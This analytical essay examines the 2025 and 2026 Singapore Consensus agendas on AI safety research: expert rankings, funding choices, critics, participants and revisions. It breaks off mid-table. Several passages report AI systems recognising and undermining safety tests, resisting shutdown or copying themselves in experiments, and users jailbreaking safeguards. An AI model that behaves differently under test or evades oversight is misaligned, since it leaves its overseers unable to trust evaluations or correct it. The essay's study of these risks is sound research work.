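The 2025 Singapore Consensus merges thirteen earlier agendas and aims to include the topics that participants suggested, a process that did not require anyone to rank them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, point out that none of the recent overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, explicitly ranks research directions. They fear that without a ranking, funders and newcomers will follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, and miss less publicised work that could do more good. A harsher objection is that a text made by merging agendas leaves out too little to guide anyone. O'Brien and colleagues do not say this, but it can be inferred from how the Consensus was drafted.

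They tried to supply a ranking themselves, in a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. The survey divided the field into 105 areas. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
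- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either scale, which left 76. The table shows the top six, the bottom three and one from the middle.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
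|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people, scheme, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools that track what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
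| 5 | Tests of cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 74 | Why very large models generalise well ("double descent") | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

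Respondents clearly preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, but the exact order means little. The top area ranked first on the ratings of three people, who all gave it 5 for importance. If a fourth person had given it 3, it would have fallen to a tie for fourth place. O'Brien and colleagues also present fifteen areas as most promising, but two of them miss the study's own cut-off, an average of at least 4 on both scales.

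The choice of respondents may have skewed the results too. Most invitations went to people who had published in the areas on the list, so many respondents may have rated their own field. The survey was anonymous, so this can't be checked. The possible bias also weakens the finding that 52 of the 53 respondents saw at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and describe the results as "directional".

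All 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy dropped out because too few people rated them. So did tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a prospect that greatly worried Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors in September 2026. These gaps reflect who answered and aren't evidence that experts consider the subjects unimportant.

The survey is more useful for finding disagreement. Respondents were most divided over designing AI systems that engineers can formally verify, a programme that Bengio, Russell and Tegmark have promoted. The twelve people who rated it gave it an average of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but their ratings varied so much that, on each scale, some must have given it 1 and others 5. The Singapore Consensus includes this approach but does not show how sharply experts disagree about whether to fund it.

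The drafters could reply that a ranking might have prevented consensus. People who agree that a dozen problems deserve study may never agree on their order, which also depends on the question asked, such as how much funding to assume. An area that looks hopeless with $10 million may look promising with $200 million. But the organisers could have polled the participants and published the ratings beside each topic, without requiring anyone to change their view. With more than 100 people at the conference, they might have collected many more ratings than there were in the survey.

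Experts from competing companies can contribute to a ranking, at least in a narrower field such as AI security. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), published by the security company Irregular, describes an agenda that Irregular wrote with RAND, an American research institute, and others. The agenda draws on more than 20 experts from AI companies, government and universities, and ranks ten priorities by importance and ten by cost-effectiveness. Many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, much as in the IAPS survey.

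The 2026 Singapore Consensus partly ranks research priorities by calling three "critical": growing misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and ways to test and control AI systems that resist oversight. Bengio and colleagues do not rank these three against each other.

### How a funder might use each document

A foundation with $10 million to spend over two years could cite the 2025 Consensus in support of very different budgets. It could split the money evenly among the thirteen numbered sections of research topics, giving each about $770,000, or it could spend everything on off-switches or on marking AI-generated images.

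The IAPS survey would narrow the choice, but it would not help the foundation divide the money, because the tractability question assumed that all $10 million went to one area. A foundation that followed the scores would fund forecasts of new abilities, an area with very few ratings. A more careful one might choose monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth but had nine raters who largely agreed. It might also choose searching for hidden abilities, which had sixteen raters and the closest agreement of all.

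The foundation would probably avoid access control, which respondents thought very important but hard to improve with $10 million. A government with far more money might fund it first. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, two-to-five-year programmes for security work that small grants cannot advance.

The 2026 Consensus would lead the foundation to one of the three critical priorities, but misuse alone covers cyber-attacks, biological weapons and sexual images, so the foundation would still have to make most of the choice itself. Both editions would be more useful after it had chosen an area, because they describe the open problems within each one and could help the foundation judge individual proposals.

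### Better methods that nobody has to use

The Singapore Consensus binds nobody and leaves out policy. These gaps matter because safe AI depends on more than better research. Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from the drafters themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods", and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers adopt good practice.

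Bengio and colleagues report, for example, a large increase in incidents of "nudification", the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, partly because some commercial providers lack effective safeguards. They consider the science of preventing image-based abuse "comparatively mature" and see the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. If a company leaves out a filter because nudification attracts customers, a fine might persuade it to add one, but a slightly better filter probably won't.

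The admission is limited because the executive summary does not say how many incidents were preventable or which ones. Open-weight models do need a scientific advance, since developers lack safeguards that reliably survive tampering. Stronger incentives could persuade a developer to delay releasing such a model, but making it safe to release requires research.

Research can also make rules easier to enforce. Song and colleagues note that existing regulations and company commitments already require developers to assess risks, and that decisions about releasing a model depend on the results. A legal duty to test a model achieves little if the tests are unreliable. Cheaper safeguards would also give companies less reason to resist them.

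The 2026 edition includes a guide that sorts the research by policy area, such as child safety and cyber misuse, but Bengio and colleagues state there that the Consensus is "not a policy document". The signatories to the International Dialogues statements go further and ask governments to place duties on developers, though they cannot impose those duties themselves. The IAPS survey also left out governance, so a funder cannot use it to choose between a new testing method and training for the officials who would enforce it.

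### Is AI a normal technology?

Eleven days before the first Singapore conference, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton University, challenged the view of AI behind much of the safety agenda. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both changed the world. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They mean "normal" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

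Their economic argument is that a new ability takes a long time to change the world, because companies have to build products around it and reorganise their work, and regulation slows them further. They also reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. If they are right, research on controlling systems far beyond human ability addresses a problem that may never arise, and its funding would do more good elsewhere.

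Narayanan and Kapoor do take misuse seriously, because a criminal can use a new AI capability without waiting for companies to adopt it. They think the danger depends on whether each capability helps attackers or defenders more. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build societal resilience so that attacks do less damage.

They have held this position since 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they warned that people who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. One impressive or disappointing model is therefore weak evidence for or against it. This also makes their thesis hard to test, and they accepted that it could look "almost tautological".

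In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that three features make a measure extraordinary: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They said that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

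A ban on releasing an open-weight model because criminals might misuse it would have at least the first two. They also doubt that such bans would last. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some success because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no comparable bottleneck and that rival states can match the leading models within months.

Their position is closer to the scientists' than it appears in the debate. They accept that voluntary testing before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare. A month earlier, the signatories of the London statement had proposed giving vetted defenders early access, though they wanted it backed by a legal agreement. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate part of the 2026 agenda. They also cite a 2026 paper by Stephan Rabanser, apparently the one he wrote with Kapoor and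 Narayanan, on the gap between AI agents' test results and their real-world reliability.

The two sides differ more over work on the models themselves. A 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in *At a glance*, compares trying to build an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If they are right, the Singapore Consensus gives too much space to removing dangerous knowledge from models and too little to protecting everything around them. It is hard to say how much Narayanan and Kapoor would change, because the Consensus does not specify how much money or effort each area should get.

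AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, defends the opposing view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. The group calls this its biggest disagreement with them.

The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter in August that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, citing what they called early evidence from two case studies. Anthropic credited AI with a quarter of the company's research that month, which seems to conflict with their claim. Both could be true, since an AI system can do a lot of well-defined work and still fail when it has to choose its own question. Two case studies are very few, and Anthropic's count of its own work is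 not independent.

### Researchers who put present harms first

Other critics think that warnings about future catastrophes draw attention away from people AI is already harming. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of AI doom as another form of hype. Their argument differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as normal. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that this case does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

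The Singapore Consensus includes many of these concerns, so it is no longer fair, if it ever was, to say that the agenda ignores present harms. In 2025, Song and colleagues asked for field tests of AI's current effects on areas including jobs, inequality, misinformation, privacy, mental health and education. The 2026 edition gives child safety and mental health their own places in the policy guide, and records that chatbots have been involved in suicides, sometimes by supporting vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans.

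It gives almost nothing priority, so they can still say that it does not put them first. But a ranking might not help them. The IAPS survey's definition of severe harm favored research on catastrophes before anyone had rated an area. It required more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so a system that wrongly denied thousands of people their benefits might not count.

Some research serves both causes. Developers can filter both child abuse images and weapons instructions out of training data, and a good system for reporting incidents could cover both suicides and cyber-attacks. But a study of how AI affects wages does little to prevent a pandemic, so a funder with limited money would still have to choose.

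### Agreement through vague wording

People can also agree on a text because each reads it differently. Nate Soares made this criticism of the AI company employees' letter. Applying it to the Singapore Consensus is an inference, but readers can test individual passages by asking whether anyone would defend the opposite and whether an outsider could tell if a project had succeeded.

The 2025 passage on secure testing does well. It calls for double-blind audits, which hide the model's parameters from the auditor and the tests from the company. Some people would object, since an auditor might insist on examining the parameters and a company might want to see the tests in advance. A funder could also check the result by hiring security experts to try to extract the parameters or discover the tests. But the passage doesn't say how much access each test needs, and auditors and companies would probably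 disagree about that.

The introduction to the section on AI's wider effects on society is weak. It ends by saying that further study will require "nuanced analysis, interdisciplinarity, and inclusion", a standard that hardly anyone would oppose and that almost any study of AI and society could claim to meet. An economist who expects AI to create jobs and a trade unionist who expects it to destroy them could both sign it without discovering that they disagree.

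Two passages are too few to show how much of the text is vague. The section on loss of control also counts against the objection, because it reports the experts' conflicting views instead of using wording that would cover them all. But the vague sentence is about the social effects that critics like Bender and Hanna care about most. They have some reason to complain that this passage, at least, lists their subject but gives researchers little idea of what to do about it.

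## Who took part, who organised it and who was missing

A government organised both conferences, and many of the Chinese participants work for institutions close to the Chinese state. Supporters of the Singapore Consensus still present it as the work of scientists rather than states. They also present it as an agreement among a hundred people whose employers and governments normally compete with one another, which would give it more weight.

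### The contributors by country and employer

The second conference again drew more than 100 people, from 13 countries, up from 11. Both editions list the contributors and their employers. The table counts each person once, by the country where their first listed employer has its headquarters, not by nationality. Google DeepMind counts as British because its headquarters are in London.

| Country of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
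|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 33 |
| Singapore | 21 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 7 |
| China | 15 | 22 |
| Canada | 8 | 4 |
| Other countries | 10 | 12 |
| International bodies, or country unclear | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 113 | 120 |

The total for 2025 is close to the 111 people listed in Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025). Two thirds of the contributors that year and nearly three quarters in 2026 worked for American, Singaporean or Chinese employers. Singapore's count rose partly because the 2026 list also names the secretariat. Without the people named only in the secretariat, Singapore would still have 29 contributors. Britain's count fell partly because Google DeepMind went from four contributors to one and the AI Security Institute from three to one.

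The next table groups the same people by type of employer. State-funded laboratories count as research institutes, but research academies that belong to a ministry count as government bodies. Distinguishing research institutes from non-profits is a matter of judgement.

| Type of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 47 | 35 |
| Non-profits, including a few unclear cases | 26 | 43 |
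| Companies | 19 | 22 |
| Government bodies and international organisations | 21 | 20 |

The shift from universities to non-profits partly reflects which affiliation people are listed under. Max Tegmark, for example, appears under MIT in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute in 2026. But seven people on the 2026 list give that institute as their first affiliation, which is a lot for one group. The institute also published the call to ban superintelligence, so critics could reasonably ask how neutral the agenda is.

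No Chinese company appears on the 2025 list. The 2026 list includes one employee each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and a smaller firm, RealAI, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on both lists, and xAI only on the 2025 one. The 2026 list is better evidence that competitors can work on a shared agenda, because it includes both American and Chinese companies. DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shaken financial markets in January 2025, is missing from both lists, as is Tencent.

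No US federal body appears on either list, and the only American public body is New York City's technology office, in 2025. The lists name contributors to the text, so a federal official could have attended without being listed. But the absence of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation stands out, because its British, Japanese and South Korean counterparts are on both lists, as is the European Union's AI Office. French and Singaporean institutes also appear in 2025. American companies and scientists still took part, which supports the view that such work can continue without every government's involvement.

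The committee in charge grew from eight people to fourteen. All eight planners from 2025 stayed, and six others joined them:

- Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI
- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, the government agency that organised the conference
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body for developers of advanced AI

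The number of members from Chinese institutions therefore rose from two to five, one more than the number from American institutions. Many of the members already knew each other. Half of the fourteen had spoken or chaired a discussion at a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, which Concordia AI (2024) hosted and a city official opened. Knowing each other probably helped them agree, but it also means that the Consensus came partly from people who had been discussing these risks together for some time.

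### What Singapore's government did

IMDA was involved in the writing as well as the logistics. Two of its officials helped to coordinate the writing in 2025. In 2026 its staff included one member of the steering committee, two of the seven writing coordinators and four of the seven members of the secretariat. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute supplied the other three secretariat members. Ten of the 2026 contributors worked for IMDA, up from four in 2025.

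In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), Singapore's digital minister told participants that the country could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete on trust instead. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". In her view, a company deciding where to put a research centre should also consider whether the place is stable and well governed.

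Teo's other reason was that small countries cannot shape AI alone but can influence international norms together. A few companies and countries control most advanced AI, so everyone else may come to depend on systems they cannot inspect. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) adds that countries have limited resources for safety research and would get more out of them by cooperating.

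The two motives can conflict. At a technology summit in Singapore in 2026, the government announced partnerships with OpenAI, NVIDIA and Google, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). A government that wants to work with these companies has a reason to prefer an agenda they can accept. It would also benefit from research that makes businesses more confident about using AI agents, the subject of a companion report to the 2026 Consensus. Still, agents had spread so quickly by then that scientists had good reasons of their own to study them.

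"Scientist-led" is a fair description of the text. All eight planners in 2025 came from universities or research institutes, as did ten of the fourteen steering members in 2026. Two of the three lead writers in 2026, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, were academics, and the third, Oskar Galeev, worked for Concordia AI. The term fits the conference poorly, because it probably would not have happened in this form without a government willing to organise it and lend its staff. Singapore was well placed to do so because it could welcome both Americans and Chinese when neither of their governments was likely to host the other's scientists for this purpose.

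### Who hosts and pays for the International Dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety depend less on any one government. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs them, works with a different local host each time. Its funders include the Packard Foundation, an American charity. The foundation's grant page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists two one-year grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The page does not give the dialogues' total budget, so it does not show whether their overall funding fell.

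These sums are small for an effort to influence the world's two leading AI powers, though a meeting of a few dozen people also costs much less than a research programme. Private money gives the scientists some freedom to criticise governments. It also invites the suspicion that wealthy Americans are paying for the series, which Chinese officials could use against it if relations worsened.

The Chinese hosts are closer to the state. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as closely involved in the dialogues. BAAI has government backing and is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. An American foundation therefore helps to pay for a series in which a Chinese organisation under American trade restrictions plays a large part. This is not improper, but a change in export or research rules could quickly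 make the meetings harder to hold.

### Taking part "in an individual capacity"

The 2026 Consensus repeats that contributors speak for themselves, so an OpenAI or Alibaba employee's participation does not commit the company to fund the research, share its results or even agree that the listed problems matter. Their participation still has some value, because they know how such a company works and were willing to help with the agenda in public. The employer probably knew about their involvement, since its name is on the list.

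The phrase is harder to take literally for officials. Someone from South Korea's safety institute who attends an AI safety conference in Singapore is presumably there as part of the job. Speaking as an individual lets the official comment on a draft without asking a ministry to approve every sentence, and lets the ministry ignore the result later. The phrase makes least sense for the IMDA staff, because their agency organised the event.

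Contributors to the Consensus commented on drafts but did not sign it, so an engineer from Ant Group may have cared only about the passages on AI agents. Signing a statement from the International Dialogues is a clearer endorsement, because those statements make specific demands. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue in 2025 and did not sign its statement, but a year later he joined the steering committee in Singapore. He may have found research problems easier to support than demands on governments, though there could be other reasons.

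### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Many of the Chinese participants also belong to a network that represents China in international talks about AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. The most detailed account comes from the Carnegie Endowment's Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* *Institute*, who conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language documents. (Elmgren later contributed to the 2026 Consensus himself.)

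The association brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Four prominent people helped build it: Yao; Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Eleven of the fifteen people from Chinese employers on the 2025 Consensus worked for member institutions, as did ten of the twenty-two in 2026. Newcomers from companies account for much of the fall in that share.

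The association works very differently from the British and American institutes, although Fu called it China's equivalent of them. Britain's institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 the Chinese association seemed to have no budget or staff of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test AI models, but the association does not. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

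The Chinese state supports the association, but it is unclear exactly how. Fu wrote that its founders had government support. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main economic planning agency, said the same at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI considered this the first public confirmation by an official. Neither Fu nor Huo said which department was responsible for the association. Singer and colleagues think a loose network also suits the Communist Party, because the party does not have to choose one institution as the national authority and can keep its options open on regulation.

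Singer and his co-authors think the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Yao, for example, told an audience in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". China's premier gave the opening address at that conference, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as something Yao says only to please foreigners. They believe the government, by contrast, mainly wanted a place in global discussions about AI, while its priority at home was economic growth.

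This reading fits the evidence well, although outsiders can only infer what Chinese leaders want. If the government were chiefly worried about dangerous models, it would probably have given its new institute money and the power to test them. But wanting a say in international discussions does not rule out real concern. The official summary of the party Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

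The ties to the state also affect what "scientist-led" means in China. Academics there often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and university presidents are usually party officials. Singer and colleagues describe research priorities at such universities as in line with national objectives. A professor at Tsinghua therefore has less freedom than one at Berkeley to oppose the government in a public text, but may have a better chance of influencing it. Chinese participants also sometimes disagree with their Western colleagues. When the association launched, Fu publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to detect.

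### Thinly represented regions and views

Both lists include few contributors from organisations outside North America, Europe and East Asia. Neither includes an employer that is clearly African, even though Kenya was a founding member of the network of safety institutes. The only obvious link to Latin America is a 2025 contributor who worked for the French research institute Inria and its branch in Chile. India had no contributors in 2025, but the 2026 list includes two from Indian organisations, one of them the IT ministry. Singapore had announced its plans for the second conference during an AI summit in India that February, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates also first appears in 2026, through the technology company G42. Bengio and colleagues list one person from the United Nations Development Programme,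 but an international agency is not a substitute for researchers from the countries it serves.

The 2026 edition covers child safety, mental health and the effects of AI on users, but no contributor obviously works for a child-protection charity, a health service or a consumer group. Prominent critics of the safety agenda, such as Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, are not on either edition's list of contributors. Neither edition explains how the organisers chose whom to invite. The "broad consensus" is therefore among the people who took part, and it might have been harder to reach if they had included more sceptics.

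The most surprising gap is in Southeast Asia, where no country except Singapore has a clearly identifiable employer on either list. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, delivered at a UN panel, Teo said that all countries should be able to engage with the technical evidence, including those without large AI research communities. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA's representatives asked for research to consider Southeast Asia's needs early. Singapore had the contacts to fill the gap, since it chairs the regional working group on AI governance and had already tested AI models for local languages and values with experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam.

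## How the agenda changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

Researchers met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to update the Consensus. The second edition is dated July, so the drafters had much more time to incorporate comments than the twelve days they had in 2025.

Bengio and colleagues revised the 2025 text instead of starting again. They used the same process of comments and redrafting, and many sentences are identical. Some old wording seems to have survived by accident. For example, the 2026 introduction still places the promising areas for cooperation in sections 1 to 3, although the 2026 edition has a fourth section, which contains one of the clearest examples, shared reporting of AI incidents.

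Each of the four chapters in the 2026 edition now opens with the main developments since the first meeting and the research needed in response. The edition also has separate sections on open-weight models, AI agents, interactions between agents, and the AI systems that companies use internally.

### Societal resilience becomes a fourth area

Song and colleagues gave societal resilience one paragraph at the end of their chapter on control. In 2026 it became a chapter because a growing number of incidents showed that "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient". The other three areas mostly depend on a responsible developer to test the model, build it safely and watch what it does. Resilience still helps if a developer does none of this, or if a criminal has stripped the safeguards from a model on a private computer.

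The chapter's material on tracing models and AI-generated images and on monitoring users for signs of misuse was carried over from the 2025 chapter on control. The sections on companies' internal use of AI and on institutions for AI agents are mostly new. So are several goals for dealing with incidents, which range from building AI tools that favour defenders to teaching the public to recognise AI propaganda and scams.

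Bengio and colleagues point out that resilience improves with practice, but that there are few chances to practise. They therefore want governments and companies to learn from today's smaller harms, such as cyber-attacks that use current models, before larger ones occur.

The chapter still covers little biology. The new summary for policymakers proposes worldwide screening of DNA orders and refers readers to the section on incident response. That section contains nothing about DNA, only a general phrase about addressing supply chains.

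### The evidence for the three critical priorities

#### Misuse

The first critical priority is preventing and preparing for misuse. On cyber-attacks, Bengio and colleagues rely heavily on Anthropic, which reported detecting and blocking a September 2025 attempt to automate attacks with its Claude models. Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable, and the drafters expected other models to match its offensive abilities and cause disruption within months.

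The executive summary also reports that new models increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. It does not specify the software, the period or a source, and the main report does not repeat the figure. Finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to more attacks, because defenders can repair the flaws they find first.

The claim that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological benchmarks is easier to trace to a source, the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) by Götting and colleagues. The test consists of questions about laboratory work, so it measures a model's knowledge, not whether a novice could carry out its advice. Several developers have also reported that they can no longer rule out a high level of biological risk, which is a reason for caution but weaker evidence than a demonstrated danger. The drafters' own forecast, that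 a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", is too vague to help a government much in planning its defences.

The figures on sexual images come from outside the AI industry. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that the number of realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large usually means the starting number was small, so an estimate from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gives a better idea of the scale. UNICEF estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

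To show how easily users get round safeguards, Bengio and colleagues cite the same 2025 public competition four times. Participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems. This is good evidence that determined people can break the safeguards, but it does not show how often criminals do so.

#### Open-weight models

The second critical priority is the safety of open-weight models, which the drafters estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. They give this range twice, attributing it only to "common benchmarks". In the section on open-weight models, they put the lag at "only several months" and cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The title of Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gives an average of around three months. This figure is probably the source of the lower end of the range, although it is an average and not a minimum. None of the sources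 cited for the lag accounts for the upper end.

The difference between a three-month and a twelve-month lag matters for policy. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, three months gives defenders very little time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. In twelve months, a hospital might be able to replace some of its old computer systems.

Research on safeguards has made some progress. The best methods in the 2026 edition withstand several hundred steps of further training on harmful data, compared with a few dozen in 2025. That is still little protection against someone with time and a suitable computer. Filtering the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after the initial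 training did.

Stephen Casper, a lead writer of both *Deep Ignorance* and the 2026 Consensus, also led the open-weight risk survey that this section cites most often. The section therefore draws heavily on one contributor's research programme, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

#### Systems that resist testing or oversight

The third critical priority concerns AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, or that otherwise undermine the people checking them. The strongest evidence comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Anthropic published this unflattering conclusion in its own report on the model.

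Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including during safety tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that people inside a company may then struggle to understand how its oversight works. They want researchers to find ways to check the supervising systems as well.

### The same subjects a year apart

The table compares passages on six subjects in the two editions.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
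|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause a loss of control | Abilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control" | The same words |
| Systems that undermine control | Some have used limited abilities "in certain scenarios" | "Now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" |
| Experts' views on loss of control | They range from implausible to likely within several years | No account of the range |
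| AI that is guaranteed to be safe | A section describing three approaches | A short passage; methods "not currently common or practical" for the most advanced systems |
| Interpretability | May reveal flaws and support arguments that a system is safe | Some developers use it, but its practical advantage is unclear |
| Companies' internal use of AI | No section | A section on measuring it and informing authorities |

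The first two rows are compatible, because a model can spoil a test without being able to escape human control. But if models can spoil tests, people can be less confident that models lack the ability to escape, because that judgement partly depends on tests.

It is also unclear how recent the judgement is. Both editions cite the International AI Safety Report for it. The 2026 reference list dates that report to 2026, but the link leads to the report's 2025 edition. The drafters seem to have reconsidered the question, even though they kept the old sentence, because they looked at newer experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist being shut down. They describe the results as early evidence about separate abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

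The 2026 edition is weaker without the account of expert opinion, which showed ministers how divided the experts were. It refers instead to "credible fears in the scientific community" that AI agents may soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. Its conclusion notes that contributors disagreed on some points, including how to rank the research, but does not give their positions on loss of control.

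### What the drafters cut

Several subjects lost their own passages in the main report:

- metrology, the science of measurement, including the discussion of insurers' methods
- ways to stop a competitor from training a model to imitate another company's
- precise edits to a finished model, for example to correct a bad habit
- "model organisms", models with deliberate flaws on which researchers test safety methods
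- corrigibility, which means designing a capable system so that it lets people change its goals or shut it down
- containment, which means keeping a risky system securely isolated and preventing outsiders from stealing it

Off-switches also moved from the main report to the companion report on agents. The 2026 edition renamed the section "AGI and ASI control problem" to "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems" and dropped the discussion of Ashby's law, which suggests a limit on what people can control. Overall, the agenda shifted from theories about very powerful future systems towards problems that companies already have.

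The 2026 edition does not explain the cuts, and a cut does not mean that researchers have solved the problem. For example, model organisms were neglected in 2025, and nothing in the 2026 edition suggests that this has changed.

Guaranteed safety shrank from a full section to part of one, even though its promoters Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all remained on the steering committee. This is evidence that committee members don't simply protect their own projects.

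The drafters also added a conclusion that is more political than the rest. They argue that treating AI as an adversarial race between great powers is in no population's interest. They also ask policymakers to make leading developers disclose more, because researchers cannot study risks that companies keep to themselves. Despite these policy requests, the Consensus still leaves out policy research.

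### A guide for officials

The guide to research by policy area covers seven subjects:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control, including the oversight of AI that helps to develop AI

Each entry explains the stakes, lists the research that experts consider most urgent, and cites the relevant sections of the main report. A health official, for example, would find methods to stop chatbots from reinforcing harmful beliefs, quick tests for unexpected risks before release, trials of the effects on users' mental health, ways to notice vulnerable users, and clear procedures for reporting harm. The main report covers this work across three chapters.

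The guide is easier to use than the 2025 text, which was organised almost entirely by technique. But it does not compare the seven areas, rank the research within them, or give costs, so the official would know what to ask researchers for but not what to fund first.

### Ten principles for AI agents

Unlike the main agenda, the *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management* mostly collects practices that developers can already try. Agents need extra safeguards because they can act directly on other systems, often before a person can intervene. Bengio and colleagues drew the report's principles from research, developers' documentation, and rules or guidance from places including China, the European Union, Singapore and the United States.

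| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs |
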